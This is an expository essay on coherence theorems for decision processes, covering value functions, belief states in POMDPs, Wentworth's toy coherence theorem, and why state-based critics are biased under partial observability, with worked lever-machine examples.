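# Coherence, value and memory in partially observable decision problems

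## Decision problems with visible and hidden states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices in a changing world. At each time step the agent sees the state of the world and picks an action, and the world then moves to a new state, partly by chance. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) works the same way, except that the agent sees only a signal of the state, such as a sensor reading. MDPs originated in operations research in the 1950s, and Karl Johan Åström described the partially observable version in 1965. Engineers and computer scientists use these models for tasks such as robot navigation, machine maintenance and aircraft collision avoidance.

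Most of that work is on planning, where the goal is given and the task is to find the best behaviour for it. One can also start from the behaviour and ask whether any goal would make it optimal, which is a question about coherence. This question is fairly tractable when the agent sees the whole state. When part of the state is hidden, the agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its goal, and both have to be inferred from those same choices.

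### A machine with visible wiring

A machine has two levers and two prizes, A and B. Its wiring is either straight or crossed. With straight wiring, the left lever yields A and the right lever yields B. Crossed wiring swaps the prizes. The agent gets one pull. The wiring is straight with probability $p = 0.7$, and the agent values A at 1 and B at 0.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build an MDP from a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The state has to contain everything about the world at one time that affects what happens next. Knowing earlier states as well would then change none of the probabilities, which is called the Markov property. The machine has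 four states: straight, crossed, prize A delivered and prize B delivered. The colour of the levers isn't part of the state because it doesn't affect anything.

Rewards can arrive at every step, but coherence is easier to study when they come only at the end. Each state $s$ at the last time step $T$ then has a final value $u(s)$, and all earlier rewards are zero. For the machine, $u(A)=1$ and $u(B)=0$. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, uses this set-up. Without the restriction, the question of coherence would be trivial, because any policy would be optimal for some choice of rewards. One could reward the agent at each step for doing whatever the policy does there, by enough to outweigh anything later.

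A policy is a rule that tells an agent which action to take based on the information available to it. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, define a policy as a sequence of decision rules, one for each time step. When the number of steps is finite, the rules usually have to differ, because an agent on its last move has no later steps to plan for. The machine problem has only one step. If the agent sees the wiring, its policy assigns a lever to "straight" and a lever to "crossed", so there are four deterministic policies.

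To find the best one, dynamic programming starts at the end and works backwards. Write $V(s,t)$ for the highest final value that the agent can secure from state $s$ at time $t$. At the end, $V(s,T)=u(s)$. If transitions are deterministic, choosing an action amounts to choosing the next state, and so

$$V(s,t) = \max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V(s',t+1).$$

From a straight machine the agent can get A, worth 1, or B, worth 0, so the straight machine is worth 1. The crossed machine is also worth 1, because the agent can get A by using the other lever. Now add an earlier step, where the agent stands at a door and can walk either to the machine or to a counter that gives out only B. The machine is worth 1 and the counter 0, so the agent should walk to the machine, and standing at the door is worth 1. We can calculate the door's value from the values one step ahead, without considering levers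 or prizes, and the same holds for problems of any length.

Where transitions are random, the agent takes the highest expected value:

$$V(s,t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s',t+1).$$

For example, if worn levers released the wrong prize one time in ten, a straight machine would be worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$.

The function $V$ is the optimal value function. To compute the value function of a fixed policy, one replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the policy picks. Working backwards takes far less computation than comparing every policy. With ten states, three actions and five decisions, there are $3^{50}$ deterministic policies, about $7 \times 10^{23}$, while the recursion compares 150 state-action pairs. It also produces a policy that depends only on the current state and the time. Puterman and Chan note that in problems with finitely many steps,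 some policy of this kind is optimal even among policies that use the whole past or choose actions at random, so an agent that sees the full state does not need memory.

### The same machine with the panel closed

When the machine's panel is closed, the agent cannot see the wiring, and the problem becomes a POMDP. A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probability $O(o \mid s', a)$ of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) instead defines each state as producing one fixed observation, so an MDP is the special case in which every state has its own observation. The closed machine is the opposite extreme, because both wirings produce the same observation, a blank panel.

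The agent can no longer match the lever to the wiring, which leaves two deterministic policies out of four. Pulling left yields A with probability 0.7 and is worth 0.7. Pulling right is worth 0.3. Tossing a coin gives something in between. Set beside the visible case, the arithmetic is:

$$\text{wiring seen:}\quad 0.7 \times \max(1,0) + 0.3 \times \max(0,1) = 1$$

$$\text{wiring hidden:}\quad \max(0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0,\;\; 0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1) = 0.7$$

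Both calculations use the same numbers. An agent that sees the wiring chooses the best lever for each wiring and then averages over wirings, whereas one that does not see it must average first and then choose one lever for both. Seeing the wiring is therefore worth 0.3 to this agent.

With a single pull the agent has no past to draw on, but in longer problems the past can help. The history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is the full sequence of observations and actions up to time $t$, and the most general kind of policy assigns an action to every possible history. There are many such policies, even in small problems. With two actions and two observations, a three-step plan that starts with an action and then branches on each observation has $1+2+4=7$ entries, which makes 128 possible plans. A five-step plan has 31 entries, which makes over two billion.

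A memoryless policy, which depends only on the current observation, is an alternative that takes less computation. van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, study memoryless policies with a separate map from observations to actions for each time step, because policies with memory scale so badly. The drawback is clear in an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, in which a robot finds its way around an office building. A memoryless robot does the same thing at every corridor junction that looks the same, on whichever floor, so it can get stuck in a loop. Some randomness in its actions helps, since it will then sometimes do the right thing at each of two identical-looking junctions, but to do much better it needs to remember where it has been.

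What it needs to remember is less than everything. The belief state $b$ is the probability distribution over environment states given the history, so $b(s)$ is the probability that the world is in state $s$, in light of all that the agent has seen and done. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

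The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula doesn't include final values, so two agents with opposite goals and the same evidence should hold the same belief.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four squares in which the third is a goal and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary squares. It tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west, though it stays put if a wall blocks the way. After the move, but before it looks, the probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It then sees no goal, which rules out the third square, and dividing the other probabilities by 0.667 gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After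 another move east, again without seeing the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth square is 0.736. The agent can roughly locate itself from two identical and rather uninformative observations because it knows what it did between them.

With two possible states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1. For the closed machine, it is the probability that the wiring is straight, which starts at 0.7. If the agent pulls the left lever and receives A, the belief rises to 1, because only a straight machine yields A from that lever. An agent with only one pull learns this too late to use it.

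Once the agent has the belief state, it can forget the history, because further detail about past actions and observations would tell it nothing more about the present state. Knowing only the most likely state is not enough, because the best action can also depend on how likely that state is. In a standard teaching problem, which appears in MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025), a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The payoff is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the other and −1 for listening, which points to the correct door 85% of the time. If the odds are even at first, one roar from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85. Opening the right door then has an expected payoff of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so listening again is better. A second roar from the left raises the probability to about 0.97 and the expected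 payoff to about 6.7, so the best action is now to open the right door, even though the tiger's most likely position has not changed.

### Two things called "state"

Puterman and Chan define the state of an MDP as all the relevant information available to the decision maker. This definition is harmless when the agent sees everything, because the agent then has all the information that matters about the world. In a POMDP, what matters in the world differs from the information the agent has, but the word "state" is still used for both, which causes a good deal of confusion.

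The environment state $s$ is everything about the world at one time that matters for what happens next. The agent state $z$ is what the agent itself retains from its history when it acts. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, define it by an update rule,

$$z_{t+1} = \phi(z_t, o_{t+1}, a_t),$$

and let the policy choose the action from $z_t$ alone. Whatever $\phi$ fails to carry over is lost to the agent for good, unless the environment happens to show it again. If $z$ is just the current observation, the policy is memoryless. If $z$ is the entire history, the agent forgets nothing. Between these lie a window of the last few observations and actions, and a finite automaton that moves among a handful of internal conditions. The belief state, in spite of its name, also belongs on this side. It is a distribution over environment states, but the agent is the one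 that holds it, so it is a kind of $z$.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the agent state and the environment state side by side and notes that the two need not resemble each other. For example, a closed machine may be crossed while the agent assigns probability 0.7 to its being straight.

Mixing them up leads to mistakes, particularly about value. Suppose the agent pulls left on the closed machine. Under this policy, the environment state "straight" is worth 1 and "crossed" is worth 0, while the agent's belief is worth 0.7. All three are correct expected final values given different information, and "the value of the state" could refer to any of them. In general, predicting what happens next requires both $s$ and $z$, since $s$ determines what the actions do and $z$ determines which actions the agent takes. Sinha and Mahajan therefore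 evaluate policies on the pair $(s,z)$, which has the Markov property even where $z$ alone lacks it.

In *a simple toy coherence theorem*, the agent has no memory apart from the state, meaning the environment state. The post later suggests that an agent might use the state to store information for the future. This would mean something like switching on a lamp on the machine and looking at it later. The lamp is part of $s$, while a memory of having seen the wiring would be part of $z$.

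### The task

Planning takes beliefs and values and returns a policy. The task here runs the other way. Someone hands over a decision problem, an account of what the agent observes and retains, and a policy. The task is to decide whether there are a starting belief $b_0$ and final values $u$, not all equal, for which the policy is optimal:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[u(s_T)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}[u(s_T)] \quad \text{for every policy } \pi' \text{ open to the agent.}$$

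A policy is coherent if the answer is yes. Equal values must be ruled out because they make every policy optimal. The restriction to policies open to the agent also matters, because it would be unfair to fault someone at a closed panel for not doing something that requires seeing the wiring. The starting belief can also include doubts about how the world works, as long as whatever is in doubt is part of the state, as the wiring is.

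Take the policy of always pulling left. With the panel closed it is coherent, and $p=0.7$, $u(A)=1$, $u(B)=0$ prove it. With the panel open, the agent takes A from a straight machine and B from a crossed one, though it could have had either prize both times, and only equal values make both choices optimal; this is the coherence theorem of the Alignment Forum post in miniature. (The test has to cover both wirings. An agent certain that crossed machines do not exist could plan to pull left on one at no expected cost.)

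## The coherence proof when the state is visible

Always pulling left fails at an open panel because there are only two prizes, so a tie between them makes all outcomes equally good. With more outcomes, an agent can be inconsistent about some and consistent about the rest, so a coherence test has to track which outcomes the policy forces to tie. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave such a test in August 2024 in *a simple toy coherence theorem*. It covers MDPs with deterministic transitions, where the agent sees the state and only the final state has value. The policy may depend on the state and the time.

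According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only for uniform final values, and these are exactly the policies whose revealed preferences are inconsistent, directly or through a chain, across all the final states. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a policy picks when several outcomes are reachable. "Optimal" means optimal from every state at every time, including states the agent would never enter by following the policy.

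One example is enough to prove the first claim. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and its policy is always to stay put. If the policy is optimal, state 1 is worth at least as much as state 2, because an agent starting in state 1 could have moved to state 2 but stayed. State 2 is also worth at least as much as state 1, because an agent starting in state 2 could have moved to state 1 but stayed. The same argument applies to every pair, so the policy is optimal only if all final states have the same value.

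### From choices to ties

For the second claim, suppose a policy is optimal for some final values $u$, and let $V(s,t)$ be the optimal value function for $u$. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable next state with the highest value.

Now take two different states at time $t-1$, and suppose the agent can get from either of them to X or to Y. From one the policy moves to X, and from the other it moves to Y. The move to X requires $V(X,t) \ge V(Y,t)$ and the move to Y requires $V(Y,t) \ge V(X,t)$, so

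$$V(X,t) = V(Y,t).$$

X and Y may be a long way from the end, but we can carry the equality forward. Write $F(X,t)$ for the final state that the policy eventually reaches from X. Since the policy is optimal, that final state must be worth as much as anything reachable from X, which means $V(X,t) = u(F(X,t))$. The same holds for Y, and therefore

$$u(F(X,t)) = u(F(Y,t)).$$

If the policy reaches the same final state from both, we learn nothing. If it reaches different final states, those two states must have equal value because of a choice the agent made many steps earlier.

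Ties are also transitive, so if $x$ is tied with $y$ and $y$ with $z$, then $x$ is tied with $z$, even if the agent never had to choose between $x$ and $z$. If the ties connect all the final states, $u$ is uniform and the policy is incoherent.

### Three prizes

Suppose the two-lever machine now pays out tickets. With straight wiring, the left lever yields a gold ticket and the right lever a silver one, and crossed wiring swaps them. A broken machine yields a bronze ticket from either lever. At a counter, the agent exchanges its ticket for a prize. A gold ticket buys A or C, a silver ticket buys B or C, and a bronze ticket buys A or C. The agent sees the wiring and the ticket, and the final state is the prize it holds.

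Here are two policies, which differ at the crossed machine and in the use of the bronze ticket:

| Situation | Options | "Gold" policy | "Left" policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight machine | gold or silver ticket | gold | gold |
| Crossed machine | gold or silver ticket | gold | silver |
| Gold ticket | A or C | A | A |
| Silver ticket | B or C | B | B |
| Bronze ticket | A or C | A | C |

The gold policy's choices at the counter require $u(A) \ge u(C)$ and $u(B) \ge u(C)$. Its choices at the machine require a gold ticket to be worth at least as much as a silver one. Since the policy turns gold into A and silver into B, $u(A) \ge u(B)$. The values 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C satisfy all three inequalities, so the policy is coherent.

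The left policy always pulls the left lever, so it picks gold over silver at one machine and silver over gold at the other. Gold and silver tickets must therefore be worth the same, so $u(A) = u(B)$. No ticket offers a choice between A and B, so this tie comes entirely from the lever choices. At the counter, the policy takes A over C with a gold ticket and C over A with a bronze one, so $u(A) = u(C)$. All three prizes are tied, and the policy is incoherent.

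If the agent changed only one choice and exchanged the bronze ticket for A, the only tie would be between A and B, and the policy would be optimal with values of 1 for A and B and 0 for C. The agent would be avoiding C and indifferent between A and B. So always pulling left can work with three prizes, although it fails with two. If we ignore which lever the agent pulls on a broken machine, there are 32 deterministic policies for this problem, and only six of them fail.

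### The converse, and how much it takes to fail

We still have to show that a policy has some non-uniform values whenever the ties do not connect all the final states. We group tied states into classes. The policy may reveal a preference for one class over another, or no preference if the agent never picked from either class when the other was within reach. These preferences cannot form a cycle, because the classes in a cycle would be tied and so would be a single class. We can therefore number the classes so that a preferred class always gets the higher number (a topological sort), and let the value of a final state be the number of its class. There are at least two classes, so the values are not uniform. They also make the policy optimal, because it never ends in a lower class when it could have reached a higher one.

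The step about circles needs some care. In an example from *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a post of April 2024, an agent holding a cookie swaps it for a carrot, an agent holding a carrot swaps it for a pizza, and an agent holding a pizza swaps it for a cookie. In each case it could have kept what it had. It never faces the same pair of options twice, so it never contradicts itself about any pair, and yet the three foods have to be tied:

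$$u(\text{cookie}) \ge u(\text{pizza}) \ge u(\text{carrot}) \ge u(\text{cookie}).$$

The theorem is true only if circles like this count as inconsistent preferences. Wentworth counts them, but says so only in passing, near the end of the proof. The whole test is cleaner if we draw an arrow from $x$ to $y$ whenever the policy ends in $x$ from a position where it could have reached $y$. Each arrow means $u(x) \ge u(y)$. The policy is incoherent exactly when one can follow arrows from every final state to every other.

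A policy must be very inconsistent to fail this test. Take a one-step problem with ten states, where the agent can stay put or move to any other state. A policy fails only if it sends the ten starting states to ten different final states, as staying put does. About one policy in 2,800 does this. A policy that never ends in one of the states is coherent, because the agent may value that state at 0 and the other nine at 1.

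How hard the coherence test is to pass depends on how it treats ties, and *Coherence of Caches and Agents* offers two options. The theorem uses the lenient one, which lets an agent choose freely between equally good options but needs a separate condition to exclude uniform values. The strict one requires the agent to choose at random between them, so every choice a deterministic policy makes implies a strict preference, and the food example becomes a contradiction. In the ten-state problem, only ten of the ten billion deterministic policies would pass the strict test, the ones that head for the same final state from every state. This seems too harsh as a test of whether an agent has a goal, because an agent with a goal can still habitually pick the same option when it is indifferent.

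Real agents are never exactly optimal, but a similar argument applies to approximately optimal policies. If a policy always gets within $\epsilon$ of the best final value, opposite choices between X and Y imply that the final states it reaches from X and Y differ in value by at most $\epsilon$. These bounds add up along a chain of such pairs. For the left policy, A is within $\epsilon$ of both B and C, so the best and worst prizes are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. Therefore, whatever the prizes are worth, that policy falls short of the best achievable value from some position by at least half the difference between the best and worst prizes.

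The theorem has no force if paths never meet. A reader pointed out under *a simple toy coherence theorem* that if the agent always starts in the same place and only one route leads to each final state, every policy is coherent, because the agent may just want the final state that it gets. Wentworth agreed. (For the same reason it matters whether a state may include a record of its own past, since a full record would keep every path separate.)

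### Values that agree with their neighbours

The earlier post explains coherence using caches. A cache stores results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. In the Fibonacci sequence, every number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. If a cache of the sequence has 3, 5 and 11 in a row, it contains an error, and we can tell without looking at the rest. A cache is coherent when all such local relations hold.

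The same idea applies to stored values. In the post's example, a player has a whole number between 0 and 99 and ten turns in which to change it, and only the last number scores. On each turn the player can double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number $n$ into $3n+1$. From 23, these moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. The stored value of having 23 at time 5 should therefore equal the largest of four neighbouring entries:

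$$V(23,5) = \max\{V(23,6),\, V(25,6),\, V(22,6),\, V(70,6)\}.$$

If every relation of this kind holds and the entries for the last time step match the scores, the whole cache is right, and a player who always moves to the highest-valued number gets the best possible result. Because the scores enter only at the last step, the relations between earlier entries are the same whatever the player's goal, so one can check them without knowing it.

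This matters for agents that learn their values, since a learned value can be wrong in ways unrelated to the goal. The post's example is a person who hears that promoting some cause is very important, comes to value promoting it, and does so whether or not it serves anything else they want.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* overstates the case when it claims that an agent whose stored values break these relations does not maximise any utility over final states. If we add 10 to every entry for time 6, the equation above becomes false, but the player still ranks the four moves in the same order and plays just as well. An incoherent cache does harm only where it changes a choice. A safer test, used later in the post and in the theorem, is whether any coherent value function fits the agent's choices, whatever numbers it stores, if any.

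### Why nothing may count before the end

The proof depends on there being no reward before the last time step, because rewards for following a policy can make any policy optimal. If $M$ is the difference between the highest and lowest final values, giving the agent a reward $k$, larger than $M$, for each action that a policy prescribes makes that policy the only optimal one. An agent that departs from it even once loses at least $k$ and can gain at most $M$ at the end.

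The left policy gives a simple example. Let A, B and C be worth 5, 1 and 0, and let $k = 6$. At a crossed machine, following the policy means pulling left, getting a silver ticket and taking B, for a total of $6 + 6 + 1 = 13$. The best alternative is to pull right and exchange the gold ticket for A, for a total of $0 + 6 + 5 = 11$. With a bronze ticket, taking C earns 6 and taking A earns 5. The left policy is now strictly better than every other policy, although no non-uniform final values alone could justify it.

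One can do the same for value functions. In the comments on the earlier post, Wentworth shows how to choose rewards that produce any value function one likes. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, set

$$r(s,a,t) = V(s,t) - V(s',t+1).$$

(His version reverses the two terms, which looks like a slip.) Every action then yields $V(s,t)$ in total, so the chosen values satisfy the dynamic programming equation with rewards included, and checking them against their neighbours reveals no inconsistency.

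The restriction can be looser than zero reward everywhere. When a reader asked about an agent that also cares about the state at some fixed time along the way, Wentworth replied that the theorem extends to sparse rewards, provided that there are long stretches without any. The theorem then constrains what the agent does in those stretches, on the way to the things it cares about. Wentworth compares them to a vacuum in physics, where the laws restrict an electric field far more than they do in places that may contain charges.

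### "Any behaviour maximises something"

A familiar objection to coherence arguments is that they are empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point against the idea that intelligent systems must pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument as follows: all behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the objection with a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that equals 1 if it makes exactly the twitch it does make in each situation, given the whole history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. Likewise, someone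 who pays to fly to Paris and back hasn't wasted any money if they wanted a trip.

The objection is correct if utility can depend on anything at all. The twitching creature's utility function is the same as the reward scheme of the last few paragraphs, because it rewards the agent for doing whatever it does. Wentworth replies that coherence concerns utility over specific things, and that the objection no longer holds once we specify them. If utility may depend only on the final prize, the only utility function the left policy maximises is a constant one. For the policy to maximise any other, the agent would have to care about levers or tickets for their own sake.

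Another reader objected that this begs the question. Theorems in this area usually start from preferences and derive a utility function, whereas this one assumes utilities over outcomes from the start. *there are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the term to mean a theorem on which any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and claims that none of the theorems usually cited is of this kind. The toy theorem isn't either, since it gives no reason why an agent should care about final states. It shows only that if an agent does have non-uniform values over final states, then for any incoherent policy, some other policy does at least as well from every starting point and better from at least one. The proof doesn't require anyone to offer the agent a series of bad trades, as such arguments usually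 do.

Wentworth replied that a utility function which fits a system's behaviour is usually about details close to the system in space and time, but that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans must be a maximiser in a less trivial sense. The reader agreed that long-range planners are more worrying, but still saw a large step from having preferences about a resource to single-mindedly maximising it. The reader's objection seems right to me as far as the theorem goes, because a policy can pass with nine out of ten outcomes tied.

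Grace defends coherence arguments differently, holding that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. An agent may therefore be in conflict with itself even when an observer could explain its behaviour as coherent. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other cannot agree on where to go and will probably drive off once the argument is over. An agent that notices such a conflict has a reason to resolve it, and Grace guesses that resolving it tends to make behaviour more goal-directed. Wentworth's test takes only the policy as input, so it cannot distinguish between the two cars.

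Coherence can also be measured by degree rather than judged yes or no. In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) accept that every policy is optimal for some rewards on states and actions, so they compare two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy uniformly at random. The second draws a reward function at random and then picks one of its optimal policies. A policy is more coherent the more likely it is under the second method relative to the first. In one version, only a random subset of transitions carries any reward, which favours simple goals. If only one transition carries reward, most policies score zero in MDPs where every state is reachable from every other, much as in the theorem.

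Xu and his co-authors trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart in small deterministic MDPs. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state permanently, which policies derived from rewards did less often. In unstructured MDPs with random transitions, however, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all policies, so such a measure has little to detect. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also defines a graded measure, and it too is relative, either to a known utility function or to a class of candidate ones.

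### Where the proof uses sight of the state

Wentworth warns that hiding part of the state destroys the proof. Sight of the state enters it in five places:

1. An agent can count on getting $V(s,t)$ only if it can tell $s$ from other states and choose the action that suits it.
2. The proof tests optimality one state at a time. This assumes that the agent can change what it does at a crossed machine without changing what it does at a straight one.
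3. A move to X reveals a preference for X over Y only if the agent knows which action leads where. Pulling left on a crossed machine is no evidence of a taste for silver tickets if the agent cannot see the wiring.
4. $F(X,t)$ is a single final state because the policy responds to nothing but the state and the time. If the agent also acted on memories, where it went from X could depend on how it had got there.
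5. The converse produces only a ranking of final states. A ranking is enough when the agent knows the outcome of each action, but an agent that is unsure of the state has to choose between gambles, and then it also matters how much better one outcome is than another.

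## Why the proof fails when the state is hidden

In *a simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth writes that hiding the state "completely destroys the proof" and that value functions over earlier states then stop making sense. He gives no example, but the two-lever machine is one.

When the panel is closed, always pulling left is optimal for $p=0.7$, $u(A)=1$ and $u(B)=0$. The theorem's test wrongly classifies this policy as incoherent because it treats getting A from a straight machine and B from a crossed one as opposite choices between the prizes, which forces $u(A)=u(B)$.

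The test is also wrong about the other deterministic policy. With the panel open, the agent has four deterministic policies, and the two that pass the test are the ones that get the same prize from both wirings. The agent can't follow either of them when the panel is closed. Its only remaining deterministic policies are always pulling left and always pulling right. Both fail the test, although always pulling right is optimal for an agent that wants A and thinks the wiring is probably crossed.

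The mistake is to count one decision as two. The test takes $u(A) \ge u(B)$ from the straight machine and $u(B) \ge u(A)$ from the crossed one. An agent at a closed panel makes a single choice that covers both wirings, and for that choice to be optimal only one inequality has to hold:

$$p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B) \;\ge\; p\,u(B) + (1-p)\,u(A), \quad\text{or}\quad (2p-1)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big) \ge 0.$$

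With $p=0.7$, this is true whenever A is worth at least as much as B.

The proof might still work with a different value function over earlier states. There are three obvious candidates, each with a different problem: the best value achievable from each state, the value of a particular policy that uses memory, and the value of a particular memoryless policy.

### The best value is out of reach

Dynamic programming values both the straight and the crossed machine at 1, but no policy at a closed panel is worth more than 0.7. In general, if $V(s,t)$ is the optimal value function for an agent that sees the state, and $V^\pi(s,t)$ is what a policy $\pi$ gets from $s$, then

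$$\sum_s b(s)\,V(s,t) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \sum_s b(s)\,V^\pi(s,t),$$

where the maximum is over policies open to the agent. This is true because no policy gets more than $V(s,t)$ from any state. The two sides are equal only if one policy is optimal from every state that the agent considers possible.

The upper bound's error is largest where the hidden information matters most, so it can change how the agent ranks its options. An error of the same size everywhere would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose the counter by the door now gives out a prize C, worth 0.8. The machine is worth 1 according to the state values, so an agent that follows them would walk to it. But the machine is worth only 0.7 when the panel is closed, so the agent should take C.

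State values also make information look worthless. Suppose the agent can open the panel by giving up a coin worth 0.1, which it would otherwise keep. Opening the panel raises the expected total, counting the coin, from 0.8 to 1. But the machine's state value is 1 whether the panel is open or closed, so paying to open it looks like a loss of 0.1. An observer who relied on state values would criticize an agent for taking C or for paying to look, though both are sensible.

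### A policy with memory does more than the state can explain

We could consider the value a given policy achieves from each state instead of the best achievable value. Suppose that on half of all days the panel is open when the agent arrives and shuts before the agent reaches the levers. On the other days the panel is shut throughout. If the agent saw the wiring, it pulls the lever that yields A. Otherwise, it pulls the left lever.

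Once the agent is at the levers, the environment state is just the wiring, because the levers work the same way whether or not the panel was open earlier. But the state alone doesn't determine the value, since a crossed machine is worth 1 to an agent that saw the wiring and 0 to one that didn't.

Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, analyse this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error. Their Theorem 4.1 is that a value function $V^\pi(s)$ with no time index is generally ill-defined when the policy depends on the history. To compute it, one needs the probability of each action in each state, and that depends on how the agent got there:

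$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

Since $s$ doesn't specify a time, the sum has to include histories of every length. But a decision problem defines a history only at a given time, and because histories grow at every step, they don't settle into a long-run distribution as states sometimes do. So $\Pr(h \mid s)$ has no meaning. Leaving out the time is harmless in $\Pr(s' \mid s,a)$, which is the same at every step, and in the belief $\Pr(s \mid h)$, where the length of $h$ gives the time.

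A learning program will still produce numbers for $V^\pi(s)$, but its target will shift as the mix of histories in its training data changes.

One repair is to restore the time index and define $V^\pi_t(s)$ as the expected result for an agent in state $s$ at time $t$. Wentworth's proof already uses time-indexed values, so Theorem 4.1 does not refute it. A crossed machine has a well-defined value of 0.5 at the moment of pulling, which is the average over days when the agent saw the wiring and days when it didn't.

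This average is wrong every day. Theorem 4.2 shows that state values, even where well-defined, are generally biased, meaning that their average over the agent's belief need not equal the true value of its history. The proof takes two histories that lead to the same belief but to different actions. Because the belief is the same, the average of the state values is the same for both histories. Their true values can differ, and when they do, at least one average is wrong. Such pairs are common. For example, an agent that turns left four times and one that turns right four times have seen the same room, but a policy can still choose different actions for them.

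Baisero and Amato prove this for values without a time index and leave open whether $V^\pi_t(s)$ is biased as well. The machine settles the matter. At the moment of pulling, a straight machine is worth 1 and a crossed one 0.5, which gives:

| What the agent saw | True value of the history | State values averaged over the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Straight wiring | 1 | 1 |
| Crossed wiring | 1 | 0.5 |
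| Blank panel | 0.7 | 0.85 |

So timed state values are biased too. They are too low for an agent that knows the wiring is crossed and too high for one that knows nothing. The errors cancel only in the average over all days, which is 0.85 for both columns.

A better repair is to give the value function both arguments. $V^\pi(h,s)$ is the expected result when the agent has history $h$ and the world is in state $s$. Like the pair $(s,z)$, this covers both the agent's behaviour and the world's response. Theorem 5.1 is that these values are unbiased for every policy and every problem:

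$$V^\pi(h) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid h)\,V^\pi(h,s).$$

After a blank panel, this gives $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$, as it should.

Wentworth's remark is therefore right about the proof but a little too strong about value functions, since one can assign values to earlier states if each state is paired with the history. But these values only help to evaluate a policy that has already been chosen. If we looked for the best policy by picking the best action for each pair $(h,s)$, we would again be letting the choice of lever depend on the hidden wiring. The agent has to average over states before it chooses an action, as it does when it assigns values to beliefs.

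### Training with a critic that receives the state

Biased state values matter in practice because a popular way to train robots uses state values. An actor-critic algorithm trains a policy, the actor, together with an estimate of future reward, the critic. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm makes that action more likely. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the full state is available, and the robot doesn't need the critic after training. Engineers therefore often feed the state to the critic but not to the actor, which makes the algorithm asymmetric.

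The robot experiments that introduced this method worked well, but Baisero and Amato point out that the camera had an unobstructed view of the whole workspace, so hardly anything was hidden. They prove that state values are unbiased if the observation always identifies the state and the policy is memoryless (Theorem 4.3).

A critic based only on the state gives the agent no credit for gathering information it needs. In the machine example, this critic assigns 0.5 to a crossed machine whether or not the agent has seen the wiring.

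Baisero and Amato tested this on eight navigation tasks that require an agent to gather information and remember it. In Heaven-Hell, for example, a corridor forks towards two exits, one worth 1 and the other −1, and the agent can find out which is which only by first visiting a priest at a third dead end. They compared critics that received the history, the state, or both. To check that the tasks required memory, they also trained one agent that received only the last two actions and observations and another that received only the last four. They tuned each method separately and ran every setting 20 times.

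The agents with short windows did badly on most tasks. The state critic was competitive on only one of the eight tasks. It failed completely on four, slowly settled on mediocre behaviour on two, and on the last one learned for a while and then collapsed. The critic with both inputs matched or beat the others on every task, and it was the only one that learned either version of Heaven-Hell.

To see why, Baisero and Amato tracked the critics' estimates at the fork of the larger Heaven-Hell maze. The state critic necessarily gave the same estimate whether or not the agent had visited the priest, while the critic with both inputs learned to give a higher estimate after a visit. All eight tasks were chosen for their demands on memory, so we can't infer how common such failures are in general.

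It is a bit puzzling that the state helps at all, since the correct update needs only $V^\pi(h)$ and the history contains everything needed to compute it. Baisero and Amato conjecture, without testing it, that the state serves as a hint about the belief, which is hard to extract from a long history, and that any state drawn at random from the agent's belief would do just as well.

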